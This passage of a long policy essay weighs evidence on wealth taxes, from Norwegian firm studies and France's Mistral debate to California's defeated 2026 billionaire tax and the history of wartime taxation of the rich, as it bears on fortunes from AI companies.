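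When an owner's wealth tax rose by 1% of their cash and other liquid assets, the share of earnings that their firm paid to them rose by about half a percentage point. The firm's investment rate fell by 0.3 percentage points the next year, and its sales growth fell by 0.45 percentage points. Employment did not clearly change.

These effects were strongest in small and medium-sized firms whose owners were not very rich. Berzins and colleagues therefore suggest raising the tax threshold instead of exempting business assets. Almost none of these owners would pay a tax that started at $1 billion.

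Bjørneby, Markussen and Røed (2022), in *An imperfect wealth tax and employment in closely held firms*, found much more favorable effects when they studied changes in the tax's rate, threshold and valuation rules between 2007 and 2017. An extra krone of wealth tax led the owner's firm to spend about 0.6 kroner more on wages in the same year, and about one krone more two years later. The extra tax had no effect on investment in machinery and buildings.

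The likely explanation is that Norway values an unlisted company by its accounts, which include machinery and bank balances but generally leave out employees' skills, customer loyalty and new ideas. An owner can therefore reduce the tax by moving personal savings into the firm and spending them on staff. One estimate that Bjørneby and colleagues cite put the taxable value of newly listed firms 91% below their market value.

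Both studies can be right. The owners that Berzins and colleagues studied faced a bigger tax bill on homes they were unlikely to sell, so the tax mainly left them short of cash. The reforms that Bjørneby and colleagues studied also changed how much tax owners could save by moving money into their firms. Even then, they estimate that going from the heaviest version of the tax to the lightest eliminated only 1,000 to 1,300 jobs, less than 0.06% of Norway's total.

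We can learn little from either result about how a wealth tax would affect someone like Dario Amodei. Anthropic's share price reflects its employees' skills and ideas, so its founders could not use the gap in Norway's wealth tax. They can also pay a tax by selling shares instead of taking cash out of the company.

Owners can also hurt their firms by leaving the country. In 2022 Norway raised its top wealth tax rate from 0.85% to 1.1% and increased its tax on dividends. Blandhol (2025), in *Curbing Tax Flight?*, compared households worth more than 100 million kroner (about $10 million) with moderately wealthy ones whose average wealth tax rate hardly changed. The share of the richer group that emigrated each year rose from 0.2% to more than 2%.

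About 40% of the emigrants owned active firms. Revenue at firms whose owners left fell by an average of 12.6% compared with firms whose owners stayed. In Blandhol's model, the reform eventually lowers Norwegian output by 1.3%. If the government also charged departing owners 1% of their firms' market value, enough of the most productive owners would stay to turn that loss into a small gain. The US already taxes its citizens wherever they live, so an American founder would have to give up citizenship as well as move to escape a wealth tax.

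### Whether fewer people would start companies

None of these studies measures whether a wealth tax discourages people who are not yet rich, which may be the effect that matters most for innovation. Jakobsen and colleagues say this effect would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to identify convincingly. Bjørneby and colleagues mention one attempt, a 2008 study that found self-employment rose by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in four countries that abolished their wealth taxes. But most self-employed people are very different from the founders of AI companies, and other taxes may have changed at the same time.

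Income taxes have been studied more extensively than wealth taxes. *Taxation and Innovation in the 20th Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2018) linked the records of American inventors since 1920 to the taxes in their states. Higher taxes led to fewer patents and made inventors more likely to work in other states. For an individual inventor, a 1% fall in the share of income left after tax went with about 0.8% fewer patents.

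When an inventor moves from New York to Texas, New York loses but the country may not, so a national tax would have a smaller effect than a state tax. The average quality of inventions did not change, which is more worrying for supporters of high taxes, because quality would have risen if taxes had discouraged only people with minor ideas.

Chetty, Bell and colleagues are less worried about the effect of taxes on innovation in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (2019). They studied the careers of 1.2 million American inventors and found that a few earn far more than the rest. A Marginal Revolution blog post of the same name (2019) explains that top inventors earn so much that a higher tax rate is unlikely to deter them, and that many other people never consider the career because they have had no contact with it. But this conclusion comes partly from a model of how people choose careers,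 whereas Akcigit and colleagues observed what inventors did when taxes changed.

A tax on billionaires would give most would-be founders little reason to change their plans. In the earlier example, ten years of the 10% tax that Saez and Zucman modeled left a founder with $14 billion instead of $39 billion. Few people would start a company for a chance at $39 billion but refuse to do it for the same chance at $14 billion, even though, at odds of one in a thousand, the average payoff would fall from $39 million to $14 million.

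Investors who back hundreds of start-ups care more about average payoffs, but much of their money comes from pension funds and university endowments, which would not owe the tax. The tax is most likely to deter founders who want lasting control of what they build and billionaires who invest their own money in other people's start-ups.

### When a wealth tax moves capital to better investors

Guvenen, Kambourov and colleagues (2023), in *Use It or Lose It*, argue that a wealth tax could make an economy more productive if it replaced the tax on income from capital. They imagine two brothers, Fredo and Michael, who have $100 million each. Fredo is bad at business and earns nothing on his money, while Michael earns 20%. The government needs to raise $5 million from them.

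| | Fredo's tax | Michael's tax | Fredo's wealth afterward | Michael's wealth afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% tax on capital income | $0 | $5 million | $100 million | $115 million |
| 2.5% tax on wealth | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $97.5 million | $117.5 million |

Under the income tax, Michael pays all the tax because he is the only one with any income. Under the wealth tax, Fredo also pays tax on the money he holds but does not use well. Over many years, more of the family's capital ends up with Michael, who earns a higher return on it.

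Guvenen and colleagues built this idea into a model of the US economy in which people differ in business ability and cannot borrow as much as they like. In the model, replacing the capital income tax with a wealth tax that raised the same revenue benefited people, on average, about as much as a 7% rise in consumption would. The best wealth tax rate in the model was about 3%.

They warn against applying these results directly to the taxes politicians are proposing. Their wealth tax replaces another tax and applies to everyone, while Sanders would add a new wealth tax on billionaires. Their tax also applies to the book value of a business, roughly what its equipment and other recorded assets are worth, rather than its market price.

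That last difference matters a great deal for AI companies. Suppose investors expect Michael to keep earning high profits and would pay $300 million for his business, while Fredo's is still worth $100 million. To raise $5 million by taxing market values, the government needs a rate of 1.25%. Michael now pays $3.75 million and Fredo $1.25 million, so the better businessman again bears most of the tax. Most of an AI founder's wealth comes from investors' expectations of future profits, and a tax on share prices would fall heavily on it.

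Another objection is that high returns don't always come from skill. Gaillard and Wangner (2021), in *Wealth, Returns, and Taxation*, distinguish returns due to skill from returns people get because they are already rich, perhaps through access to better deals. If Michael earns 20% only because he is rich, giving him more capital may not make the economy more productive. *Heterogeneous Returns and Wealth Tax Neutrality* (2026) adds that the tax speeds up concentration where high returns come from structural advantages or winner-take-all markets. Guvenen and colleagues, however, tested a version with pure monopoly profits and say their main conclusions held.

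People worried about political power should be uneasy about the argument even if it is right. Michael ends up with about 21% more than Fredo under the wealth tax, compared with 15% more under the income tax. If Michael founded a dominant AI company, the reform that makes the economy more efficient also leaves him with more money to spend on politics.

### The French argument over Mistral

All these issues came up in France in 2025, when politicians debated Zucman's minimum tax of 2% on fortunes above €100 million. Opponents' favorite example was the French AI company Mistral, which investors valued at €11.7 billion in September although it had not made a profit. Its three founders, Arthur Mensch, Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, each owned at least 8% of the company and had about $1.1 billion on paper, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mistral’s Three Founders Become First AI Billionaires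 in France* (2025).

An 8% stake was then worth about €936 million, so each founder would have owed almost €19 million a year. Zucman's tax is a minimum, so people who already pay 2% of their wealth in income tax and property wealth tax owe nothing more, as he explained in The Connexion's *Gabriel Zucman on France's 'Zucman tax'*. But a founder living on a salary would have paid far less than 2% in those taxes.

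French Tech Journal's *Wealth Tax Smackdown* summarizes a debate about Gabriel Zucman's proposed wealth tax between Zucman and the economist Philippe Aghion, who won a Nobel prize in October 2025 for work on innovation. Speaking to an audience of founders, Aghion argued that founders like Mistral's put their money back into their companies and cannot spend a valuation that might collapse. He feared that the tax would force them to sell to foreign buyers and make France miss the AI revolution. Members of the French Senate, which had rejected the tax in June, worried that AI companies would leave the country.

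Zucman replied that cases like Mistral's were a few dozen exceptions among about 1,800 households, and that the government could find solutions for them. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand reported that one of his solutions was to let founders without cash pay in shares. Each Mistral founder would hand over 2% of their holding, or about 0.16% of the company.

Paying the tax in shares is a good solution for founders who lack the cash to pay it. It also addresses most of the concern about volatile valuations, because the state gets the same number of shares whatever they are worth. If Mistral had failed the next year, its founders would not have paid millions of euros in tax on wealth that no longer existed. The state would not need to sell the shares to foreigners. But the founders would still lose 2% of their stakes every year, so paying in shares would not stop someone who would move abroad to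 avoid that loss.

Il Foglio's *Mistral AI is growing in France* (2026) calls payment in shares an expropriation and suggests that Mistral might not have doubled its value if France had adopted the tax. The company raised €3 billion in September 2026, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The tax seems unlikely to have prevented this, since it would have taken no money from Mistral. The founders would have given up about half a percent of the company between them in the first year, far less than the 14% or so bought by the new investors, led by Samsung of South Korea. The tax could have done serious damage if it had led the founders to leave, and Blandhol's findings from Norway make that fear more reasonable.

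Aghion has suggested several compromises, including a 0.5% rate with exemptions for young firms, or a tax that excludes business assets. Either might suit a government that wants some revenue without upsetting founders. But excluding business assets would make the tax nearly useless as a limit on political power, because AI fortunes consist almost entirely of shares in businesses. An exemption for young firms would weaken that limit less if it only postponed the tax. A founder who deferred a 2% annual tax, payable in shares, for five years would then owe a little under 10% of the stake.

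In August 2026, Aghion and other economists revived a proposal to reduce inheritance tax for rich people who give part of their estates to foundations that support research, innovation and industry. The donors would choose the foundations, so they would keep much of their influence.

### Much higher tax rates

The Danish and Norwegian taxes had top rates of about 1% to 2.2%, while shrinking the largest fortunes would probably take a rate of 8% or more. An investor earning a 7% return still gains by saving under a 2.2% tax, but under a 10% tax would get poorer even if they saved everything.

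If a wealth tax made typical after-tax returns negative, people might react in ways the studies don't cover. The Danish estimates describe how wealth changes when the after-tax return rises or falls by a certain percentage, so they can't sensibly be used to predict what happens when that return is negative. Billionaires might spend much faster, give their money away, or put all their effort into avoiding the tax. Founders whose shares were growing by 30% a year might hardly react, because they would still be getting richer.

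Economists would also struggle to measure how a heavy tax on the 938 US billionaires affected innovation, because so few people would pay it. If the tax deterred only one person, who would have founded the next Nvidia, the loss could be enormous and no statistical study would detect it. The loss could also be close to nothing, because someone else might have started much the same company, just as several AI companies have built similar models within months of one another.

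## Whether the wealthy can block the tax

Even a wealth tax that did no harm to investment would have to become law, and the people who would pay it can afford to fight it. This complicates the case for using the tax to limit political power, because if the very rich are powerful enough to threaten democracy, they may also be powerful enough to stop the tax. Voters might pass it anyway, but that would suggest the rich were less powerful than this case assumes.

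If Culpepper is right about quiet politics, rich people could win on technical questions and still lose a statewide vote, which makes the second half of the puzzle easier to answer. The first half depends on what happens when voters and legislators consider wealth taxes. California voted on one in November 2026, and the billionaires who opposed it won.

### What a few rich people have at stake

In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish formal power, which comes from political institutions such as the right to vote, from actual power, which also depends on money, organization and force. In their model, an elite that loses formal power makes up for it by investing more in actual power, for example through lobbying, bribery or violence. Its members have good reason to do this because they are few and each has a lot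 to lose. In some versions of the model, this investment completely cancels what the majority gained from democracy. The paper's main example is the American South after the Civil War, where freed men got the vote but white landowners kept control of the economy and eventually stopped most Black people from voting.

The political scientist Jeffrey Winters argues in *Oligarchy* (2011) that very rich people disagree about many things but share an interest in "wealth defense", which means protecting their property from seizure and their income from taxes. American courts and police already protect their property, so they concentrate on taxes. They pay lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to do most of this work, and do not have to hold office themselves.

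The sums at stake in California fit both theories. Proposition 40's drafters expected the proposed tax on billionaires to raise about $100 billion from roughly 200 people, an average of $500 million each. Divided among 39 million Californians, that is about $2,600 each. Sergey Brin's possible tax bill was about $13 billion, so the $102 million he gave to the opposing committee was worth spending if it raised the chance of defeat by 0.8 percentage points. Ordinary supporters had no similar financial reason to give, because a $100 gift would hardly change the odds of receiving $2,600 worth of public services.

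Not every billionaire defended their wealth in this way. Jensen Huang said in January 2026 that he was "perfectly fine" with the tax. But opponents did not need every billionaire to contribute, since Brin alone supplied more than a quarter of their money.

### Propositions 40, 41 and 42

Californians can put a law or a constitutional amendment on the ballot by collecting enough signatures. A health care workers' union, SEIU-UHW, used this procedure to propose a one-time 5% tax, mainly to make up for federal cuts to health care. According to the California Budget & Policy Center, the tax would have applied to the worldwide wealth of people who lived in California on January 1, 2026, and were worth more than $1 billion at the end of the year. Taxpayers could have paid over five years. The tax would have excluded real estate and certain pensions and retirement accounts.

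Governor Gavin Newsom tried to negotiate the measure off the ballot. In June the union offered to scale it back, according to ABC News' *California labor union offers to scale back billionaire tax proposal after pushback* (2026). The full 5% tax still went to the voters.

Opponents campaigned against the tax, and Brin's committee, Building a Better California, also helped fund two rival measures. Either one could have canceled the tax even if a majority had voted for it, because if two measures on the same ballot conflicted, the one with more "yes" votes would prevail.

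- Proposition 41 required audits of programs funded by certain new taxes and made all new state taxes count toward a spending limit that voters approved in 1979. The California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Taxes That Exclude Revenues From State Spending Limit*, part of the official voter guide, warned that courts could find it in conflict with Proposition 40.
- Proposition 42 banned new state taxes on financial assets, business interests and other personal property, as well as most retroactive taxes. The guide's chapter on it, the California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*, gave the same warning.

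Voters were rejecting Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2% when the Associated Press called the race on November 9. *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax* (Hwang, 2026), a CalMatters article, puts the opponents' contributions at $378.4 million. That figure includes money for the two rival measures, and other reports go as high as $425 million. Supporters raised $33.5 million, according to The Santa Clara's *California Voters Reject Prop. 40 Billionaire Tax* (2026). California has about 23 million registered voters, so opponents had around $16 for each voter and supporters less than $1.50.

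Proposition 42 passed with 51.3%, while Proposition 41 failed. CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026) gives December 11 as the deadline for certifying the count, so this percentage could still change slightly.

The rival measures had many of the same donors, so money alone probably does not explain why only one passed. The campaign for Proposition 42 told voters that the measure would protect their pensions and savings. The tax would not have touched ordinary people's savings, but a ban on taxing them must have sounded more attractive than a program of audits. Proposition 42 also had better allies. Newsom endorsed it, and its signed supporters in the voter guide included unions of firefighters, police officers and construction workers, whereas Proposition 41 relied mostly on accountants, business groups and a taxpayers' association. Still, Proposition 42 had plenty of money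 to spread its message. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) report in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that it received $159 million, mostly from billionaires.

Californians can lift the new ban by a simple majority vote, even though it is part of the state constitution. Proposition 40 was itself partly a constitutional amendment, so another attempt would not need a larger majority. SEIU-UHW says it will try again in 2028 if the legislature does not find another way to fund health care, but it would have to ask voters to lift a ban that many of them think protects their retirement. The ban places a greater restriction on the legislature, which can no longer pass its own wealth tax without first going back to the voters. The ban would not affect a federal wealth tax.

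### What the money did

Supporters blamed the defeat on the billionaires' spending, but Newsom, both candidates for governor, the state's largest teachers' union and Planned Parenthood also opposed the tax. The state Democratic Party and the California labor federation supported it.

Some of these opponents had reasons that did not depend on billionaires' donations. About 90% of the revenue would have gone to health care. Schools would have received less than from an ordinary tax increase, because the measure avoided a rule that guarantees them a share of state revenue. The money would also have run out after a few years, while the federal cuts might continue. Lost Coast Outpost's *Tax the Rich -- Sometimes. California Voters Sent Mixed Signals With Ballot Measures* (2026) quotes the political scientist Thad Kousser, who called the focus on health care "an unforced error".

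Newsom's main objection was that billionaires would leave California and stop paying income tax there. A governor's worry about losing that revenue gives rich people influence even if they never donate to a campaign. The state's budget analysts expected a modest loss, probably less than $1 billion a year. The objection is also much weaker against a national tax, which billionaires could not avoid by moving to another state. Newsom says he supports a national minimum tax on billionaires, but he describes it as making them pay at least the tax rate their workers pay, which differs from taxing their net wealth.

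Support for Proposition 40 fell by six points in the two months before the election, from a narrow lead to a clear defeat. The tax needed another 2.8% of voters to pass, so the opponents' advertising may have decided the result if it caused about half of that fall. But support for ballot measures often falls as an election approaches, because undecided voters tend to vote "no".

Research on earlier campaigns suggests that spending influenced votes. Older studies had found that only spending against a ballot measure worked. Thomas Stratmann, in *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (2006), compared how Californians voted on the same measures in places with different amounts of television advertising. He found that both sides' advertising changed votes, and that supporters' advertising was at least as effective as opponents'.

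John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser reached a similar conclusion in *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), a study of California ballot measures from 1976 to 2004. They argued that supporters spend most when they expect to lose, so a simple comparison makes their spending look ineffective. After correcting for this, they found that spending in favor of a measure substantially raised its chance of passing and that spending against it lowered that chance.

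These findings suggest that an eleven-to-one financial advantage should help a lot. But hardly any campaigns in these studies were as expensive as this one, and the last $100 million probably changed far fewer votes than the first. Supporters' lack of money may have hurt them more than the size of the opposing fund, because they had only $33.5 million to answer three sets of arguments.

The governor's opposition could do damage even without such a large fund behind it, as an earlier California vote shows. In 2022, Proposition 30 would have raised taxes on incomes above $2 million, mostly to pay for electric cars and charging stations. Its supporters had more money than its opponents, largely because the ride-hailing company Lyft gave them over $45 million. The teachers' union opposed it, as did Newsom, who appeared in a television advertisement against it. In polls by the Public Policy Institute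 of California, support fell from 55% in September to 41% in October, and the measure won only 42% of the vote.

That is more than twice the fall in support for Proposition 40. It suggests that Newsom and the teachers might have defeated the billionaire tax even if Brin had stayed out of the campaign. But the effect of their opposition is hard to separate from the effect of rich donors' money, because campaigns need money to tell voters who is on their side. In 2022, for example, rich Californians helped pay for the advertisement featuring Newsom.

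### How other votes on taxing the rich turned out

*California's election featured a big showdown over taxes* (Walters, 2026) treats the defeat as part of Californians' long habit of rejecting or limiting taxes. Other results from the same day make this doubtful. Voters made an existing tax on high incomes permanent, refused to make it harder for local governments to raise taxes, and approved several local taxes. They apparently objected to the wealth tax in particular, or to what they had heard about it.

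Votes in other places have gone both ways.

| Vote | Question | Share on the side of the tax | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2020 | Allow higher income tax rates for the rich | 47% | Lost |
| Massachusetts, 2022 | Add a 4% tax on income above $1 million | 52% | Won |
| Washington State, 2024 | Repeal a 7% tax on large capital gains | 64% | Tax kept |
| Switzerland, 2025 | Tax inheritances above 50 million francs at 50% | 22% | Lost |
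| California, 2026 | Tax billionaires' wealth once at 5% | 47% | Lost |

In Massachusetts, teachers' unions were the main funders of the campaign for the tax, and supporters spent about twice as much as opponents. In Washington State, a hedge fund manager, Brian Heywood, paid for much of the effort to put the repeal on the ballot, but nearly two-thirds of voters voted to keep the tax. Rich opponents can therefore lose, at least when unions are united and well funded.

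Illinois shows that matching the opponents' money may not be enough. Governor J.B. Pritzker, a billionaire, gave about $58 million to the campaign for higher taxes on the rich, and the hedge fund billionaire Ken Griffin gave about $54 million to the opposing campaign. Opponents warned that the legislature would later use its new freedom to raise taxes on the middle class. That argument resembles the one for Proposition 42, and voters may find it persuasive whoever pays to spread it.

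The Swiss vote is the hardest to blame on campaign money, because advertising could not plausibly explain a gap as large as 56 percentage points. The government and parliament opposed the tax, and business owners threatened to leave. Many voters probably also thought a 50% tax was excessive or would force heirs to sell family firms. The Swiss are not against taxing wealth as such, since every canton already has an annual wealth tax, which is also paid by people far less wealthy than the richest.

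The wording of the question may also have mattered. Unsure voters tend to vote "no". In Washington State, a "no" vote kept the tax, while in the other four places it prevented a new one. It is therefore easier to defend a tax that a legislature has already passed than to win a new one in a referendum.

None of the taxes that won these votes would shrink a founder's fortune, because they apply only to income or to gains from selling assets. These victories are encouraging for people who want the rich to pay more, but they are weaker evidence that a tax taking billions of dollars from individual billionaires every year could pass, because its targets would have much more reason to fight it.

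### Getting a tax through a legislature

The US has no national referendums, so a federal wealth tax would have to pass both houses of Congress. The president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override a veto, and the tax would then probably have to survive a challenge in the Supreme Court. Opponents could block it by winning at any one of these four stages. If a popular tax had an 80% chance of getting through each stage, it would have a 41% chance of getting through all four. If opponents could cut the chance at each stage to 70%, the total would fall to 24%. Rich people could therefore stop the tax by having a little influence at several stages, without controlling Congress.

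France had a similar fight over Zucman's 2% minimum tax. The National Assembly passed it in February 2025 by 116 votes to 39, with most members absent or abstaining, and the Senate later rejected it. In a September poll commissioned by the Socialist Party, which backed the tax, 86% of respondents supported it. But on October 31 the Assembly voted it down by 228 to 172.

Some French billionaires tried to influence the debate. Bernard Arnault, the country's richest man and the owner of two national newspapers, publicly attacked Zucman as a far-left activist. But this doesn't show that billionaires overruled the public, because the centrist and right-wing parties had long opposed wealth taxes, and many members who had not voted in February turned up in October. The poll may also overstate how firm the public's support was. Californians' support for their tax faded after months of arguments against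 it, and French voters might have reacted the same way to a referendum campaign.

### Whether waiting makes the tax harder to pass

If Krugman's spiral is real, a wealth tax should get harder to pass as AI fortunes grow. The evidence from elections does not clearly support this.

In 2010, Washington State voters rejected a proposed income tax on high earners by 64% to 36%. In March 2026 the legislature passed a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and in November voters defeated an attempt to repeal it. Between 2010 and 2025, the combined wealth of the 400 richest Americans grew from about $1.4 trillion to $6.6 trillion. Massachusetts voters rejected graduated income taxes five times between 1962 and 1994 before they approved the tax on millionaires in 2022. Both comparisons are imperfect. In Washington, the 2010 proposal would have reached people with much lower incomes than the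 2026 tax, and a "no" vote blocked the tax in 2010 but kept it in 2026. Still, these results are evidence against the idea that larger fortunes steadily make such taxes harder to pass.

One reason may be that the size of their fortunes did not limit billionaires' spending. The $378.4 million was less than 0.02% of the wealth of California's billionaires. If their fortunes doubled, they would have more at stake and so more reason to spend, though voters can watch only so many advertisements. The tax would also raise twice as much, and larger fortunes might make the public angrier. A Berkeley poll just before the election found that Californians had become more favorable to taxing billionaires in general even as support for Proposition 40 fell. The AI super PACs' poor results also suggest that new AI money does not easily win elections for an unpopular cause.

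Waiting could still make the tax harder to pass in ways that election results would not show. Rich people might buy more media companies, or use their access to officials to keep a proposal from reaching a vote. As AI companies go public, more people will own their shares through pension funds, so warnings that a wealth tax threatens retirement savings may become more convincing. If Kulveit is right that AI will weaken ordinary people's leverage over the state, past elections are a poor guide to future ones, because voters had that leverage in all of them.

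Moving too soon is also risky, because a failed attempt can strengthen the tax's opponents. Before 2026, California's constitution did not ban new state taxes on financial assets. Brin and other donors created the ban in response to Proposition 40, and Mark Zuckerberg negotiated his new non-voting shares at Meta while the tax was still a threat. Supporters worried about delay therefore have to weigh it against the risk of another campaign without enough money or the support of the governor and the teachers. Some countries have imposed very heavy taxes on the rich, particularly during wars, when the case for shared sacrifice was unusually strong.

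## When democracies have taxed the rich heavily

California's voters rejected a one-time 5% tax on billionaires, but several twentieth-century democracies taxed the highest incomes at more than 70%, and a few also took a large share of people's wealth. Most of these taxes began during or soon after the two world wars. Whether similar taxes could return depends on why war made them acceptable.

### What mass wars did to tax rates

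For their 2016 book, *Taxing the Rich*, the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected the top rates of income and inheritance tax in twenty countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America, from 1800 to 2013. Top rates were very low in the nineteenth century, rose enormously in the twentieth and then fell again, as they explain in the first chapter, *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?* Governments kept growing while the rates fell, so the growth of government cannot explain the whole pattern.

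No country's top income tax rate exceeded 10% before 1914, Scheve says in *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, a Freeman Spogli Institute interview. The American top rate then rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

To separate the effect of war from other changes of the time, Scheve and Stasavage compared countries that raised mass armies with countries that did not. *Taxation as Compensation*, Daniel Hemel's review of their book, gives their figures for the First World War. Between 1913 and 1920, the average top income tax rate rose from 4% to 63% in countries that mobilized and from 10% to 17% in the others. The gap may have been smaller, because a chart of the same comparison in Scheve and Stasavage's 2015 slides only goes up to 50%.

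The slides also give an estimate based on all mass wars since 1816. After accounting for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected every country at once, they estimate that a mass war raised the top income tax rate by 15 to 17 percentage points. According to Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), a separate study by Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion for rich countries, counting a war as a mass war if more than 2% of the population served.

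### The compensatory argument

Scheve and Stasavage think people support heavy taxes on the rich when they believe the state has favored the rich in some other way. They call this a "compensatory" argument. The more common argument, that rich people can better afford to pay, leaves many voters unmoved because they think fairness means the same tax rate for everybody. But people who want the state to treat everyone equally can accept a higher tax on the rich if it makes up for unequal treatment elsewhere.

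Conscription gave advocates of high taxes a very strong argument. The state forced young men to risk their lives, while older and richer people mostly stayed at home and factory owners profited from war orders. Britain's Labour Party called for a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men. Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917, but the government announced conscription in May and introduced one in July.

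Scheve and Stasavage also classified speeches about income tax in the British parliament. Hemel reports that compensatory arguments made up less than 6% of the fairness arguments before the war and 62% during it. British taxes changed as these speakers wanted. Between 1913 and 1918, the total tax burden rose from 8% to 42.5% on an income of £10,000 and from 4.4% to 9% on an income of £150.

After the Second World War, memories of shared sacrifice faded and politicians had to defend high tax rates in other ways. Scheve and Stasavage think this made it inevitable that rates would eventually fall. They do not expect another era of mass armies, because drones and precision missiles have made such armies less useful.

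### Why votes and inequality explain less

Scheve and Stasavage found little sign that poor people taxed the rich more heavily once they got the vote. Giving all men the vote changed the top income tax rate by between −5 and +2 percentage points, depending on the version of their model. They had already found in *Democracy, War, and Wealth* that inheritance taxes did not rise with the vote either, even though governments could collect them without a large bureaucracy. Hemel complains that their book does not consider the effect of votes for women, which other researchers have linked to more progressive policies.

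Democracy did matter once a war had begun. In one version of the model, mobilization raised the top rate by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by only 1 point elsewhere. In another version, the figures were 16 and 11.

Rising inequality was not enough to raise taxes either. Countries with higher top tax rates had less inequality in later years, but countries with more inequality did not go on to adopt higher tax rates. This weakens the hope that AI fortunes will provoke a tax simply by becoming enormous. Supporters of a progressive income tax in sixteenth-century Florence already appealed to the fear that great wealth would corrupt politics, but that fear has rarely been enough to win heavy taxes.

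Scheve and Stasavage accept that American lobbyists have protected some tax breaks, but they doubt that the influence of the rich, which a believer in Krugman's spiral would blame for stopping these taxes, explains the general pattern. Sweden, for example, abolished its inheritance tax in 2004 and its wealth tax three years later, although there is far less private money in its politics than in American politics.

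### Persuasion or bargaining power

Hemel accepts that mass wars raised taxes on the rich but doubts that arguments about fairness were the reason. If young men were risking their lives, fairness might just as well have required everyone at home to pay more, not only the rich. The timing also fits the fairness explanation poorly. America's top income tax rate stayed above 90% for a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70% just as the government was sending large numbers of conscripts to Vietnam.

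Hemel suggests that workers won high taxes on the rich because the state badly needed them as soldiers. Politicians may have talked about fairness while responding to this bargaining power. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) studied up to 18 countries and concluded that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it.

*The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev 2025) offers better evidence that sacrifice changed what voters wanted. War debts affected all of Britain, but some places lost many more men than others. Tchaouchev used the home addresses of about 840,000 dead soldiers to compare parliamentary constituencies in England and Wales. For each extra percentage point of local conscripts who died, left-wing parties gained about half a percentage point of the vote in elections between 1918 and 1935. Members of Parliament from places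 with more deaths were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and this effect was strongest among Conservatives.

By then the army no longer needed these voters, so their bargaining power as soldiers cannot be the whole explanation. Tchaouchev does not rule out that the government also taxed the rich to pay its enormous debts.

Governments that think they need rich people's investment may hold back from taxing them heavily. *War mobilization or war destruction?* (Haffert, 2019) found that countries whose factories and buildings had suffered severe damage raised taxes on the rich much less than other countries that mobilized for war. In postwar German debates, politicians worried that high taxes would slow rebuilding. A government that thinks it must build data centers quickly to compete with China could also limit taxes on the rich.

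### Bank bailouts and the limits of peaceful change

In *‘Tax the rich’?* (2019), the political scientist Julian Limberg used the 2008 financial crisis to test the compensatory argument in peacetime. Many governments had rescued banks with public money, which looked like a favor to the rich people who had profited from risky lending. Limberg compared 25 countries that had a banking crisis with 97 that did not. By 2014, top income tax rates had risen by about 4 percentage points in the crisis countries relative to the others.

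A need for money would not explain this increase well, because sales taxes, which raise a lot of money from everyone, rose no faster in the crisis countries. Government debt also led to higher top rates only when it followed a banking crisis. But the increase of 4 points is small compared with those of the world wars, and Limberg did not study wealth taxes.

Limberg and Laura Seelkopf also traced the origins of net wealth taxes in 45 countries. They found that governments had often introduced these taxes as emergency measures in severe economic crises, while war made only a slight difference, according to King's College London's *Are we about to see the return of wealth taxes*. A crisis may therefore be enough to bring in a wealth tax, but few of these taxes had rates high enough to shrink a large fortune.

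The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality* (2017) that every major fall in inequality on record came from mass war, violent revolution, the collapse of a state or a deadly plague. The world wars reduced inequality partly through taxes, but bombs, inflation and government controls also destroyed the wealth of the rich.

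Some countries that hadn't fought also became more equal after 1945. Scheidel attributes this to the wars too, because the wars and the fear of communism changed what people everywhere expected from governments. That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to test, since almost any peaceful reform of the period could count as an effect of violence. He also says, in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality*, that "History does not determine the future." And he is explaining large changes across whole societies, whereas a tax on 938 billionaires could weaken them politically without making most people's incomes much more equal.

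### Roosevelt's tax on one man

In June 1935, President Franklin D. Roosevelt asked Congress for higher taxes on large inheritances and very large incomes. He argued that great accumulations of wealth preserved a "great and undesirable concentration of control in a relatively few individuals" over other people's jobs and welfare. Like Paine, he was especially hostile to inherited fortunes, and he compared inherited economic power to the inherited political power that the country's founders had rejected.

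Time's *Taxation* observed that no president had before made redistribution the main purpose of a tax proposal. Roosevelt also had an electoral motive. Senator Huey Long of Louisiana, who said "Amen" to the president's message, was attracting huge support for a plan to cap personal fortunes.

Congress rejected the new inheritance tax but raised the top rate of the existing estate tax to 70%. It also raised the top income tax rate from 63% to 79%, on income above $5 million a year (about $120 million today). According to The Saturday Evening Post (2011), only John D. Rockefeller earned that much. This was probably the oil magnate's son, who by then had most of the family fortune. According to EBSCO's *Revenue Acts*, most historians agree that the law redistributed little income.

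Two less famous measures from that summer probably did more to limit corporate control. Congress began to tax dividends that one company paid to another, which made it more expensive to control a long chain of companies through a small stake in the one at the top. It also passed a law that broke up many of the holding companies that dominated electricity and gas.

In 1944, the top income tax rate was 94% and applied to income above $200,000. The war, in which millions of Americans were serving, led to a rate that covered thousands of people and was even higher than the one the argument about power had produced for one man during the Depression.

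### The breakup of Japan's family empires

Before 1945, a few families controlled much of Japanese industry through conglomerates called zaibatsu. The four largest, Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, held about a quarter of the capital of all Japanese companies by the end of the war. The American-led occupation thought the zaibatsu had helped make Japan's militarism possible and set out to destroy their power.

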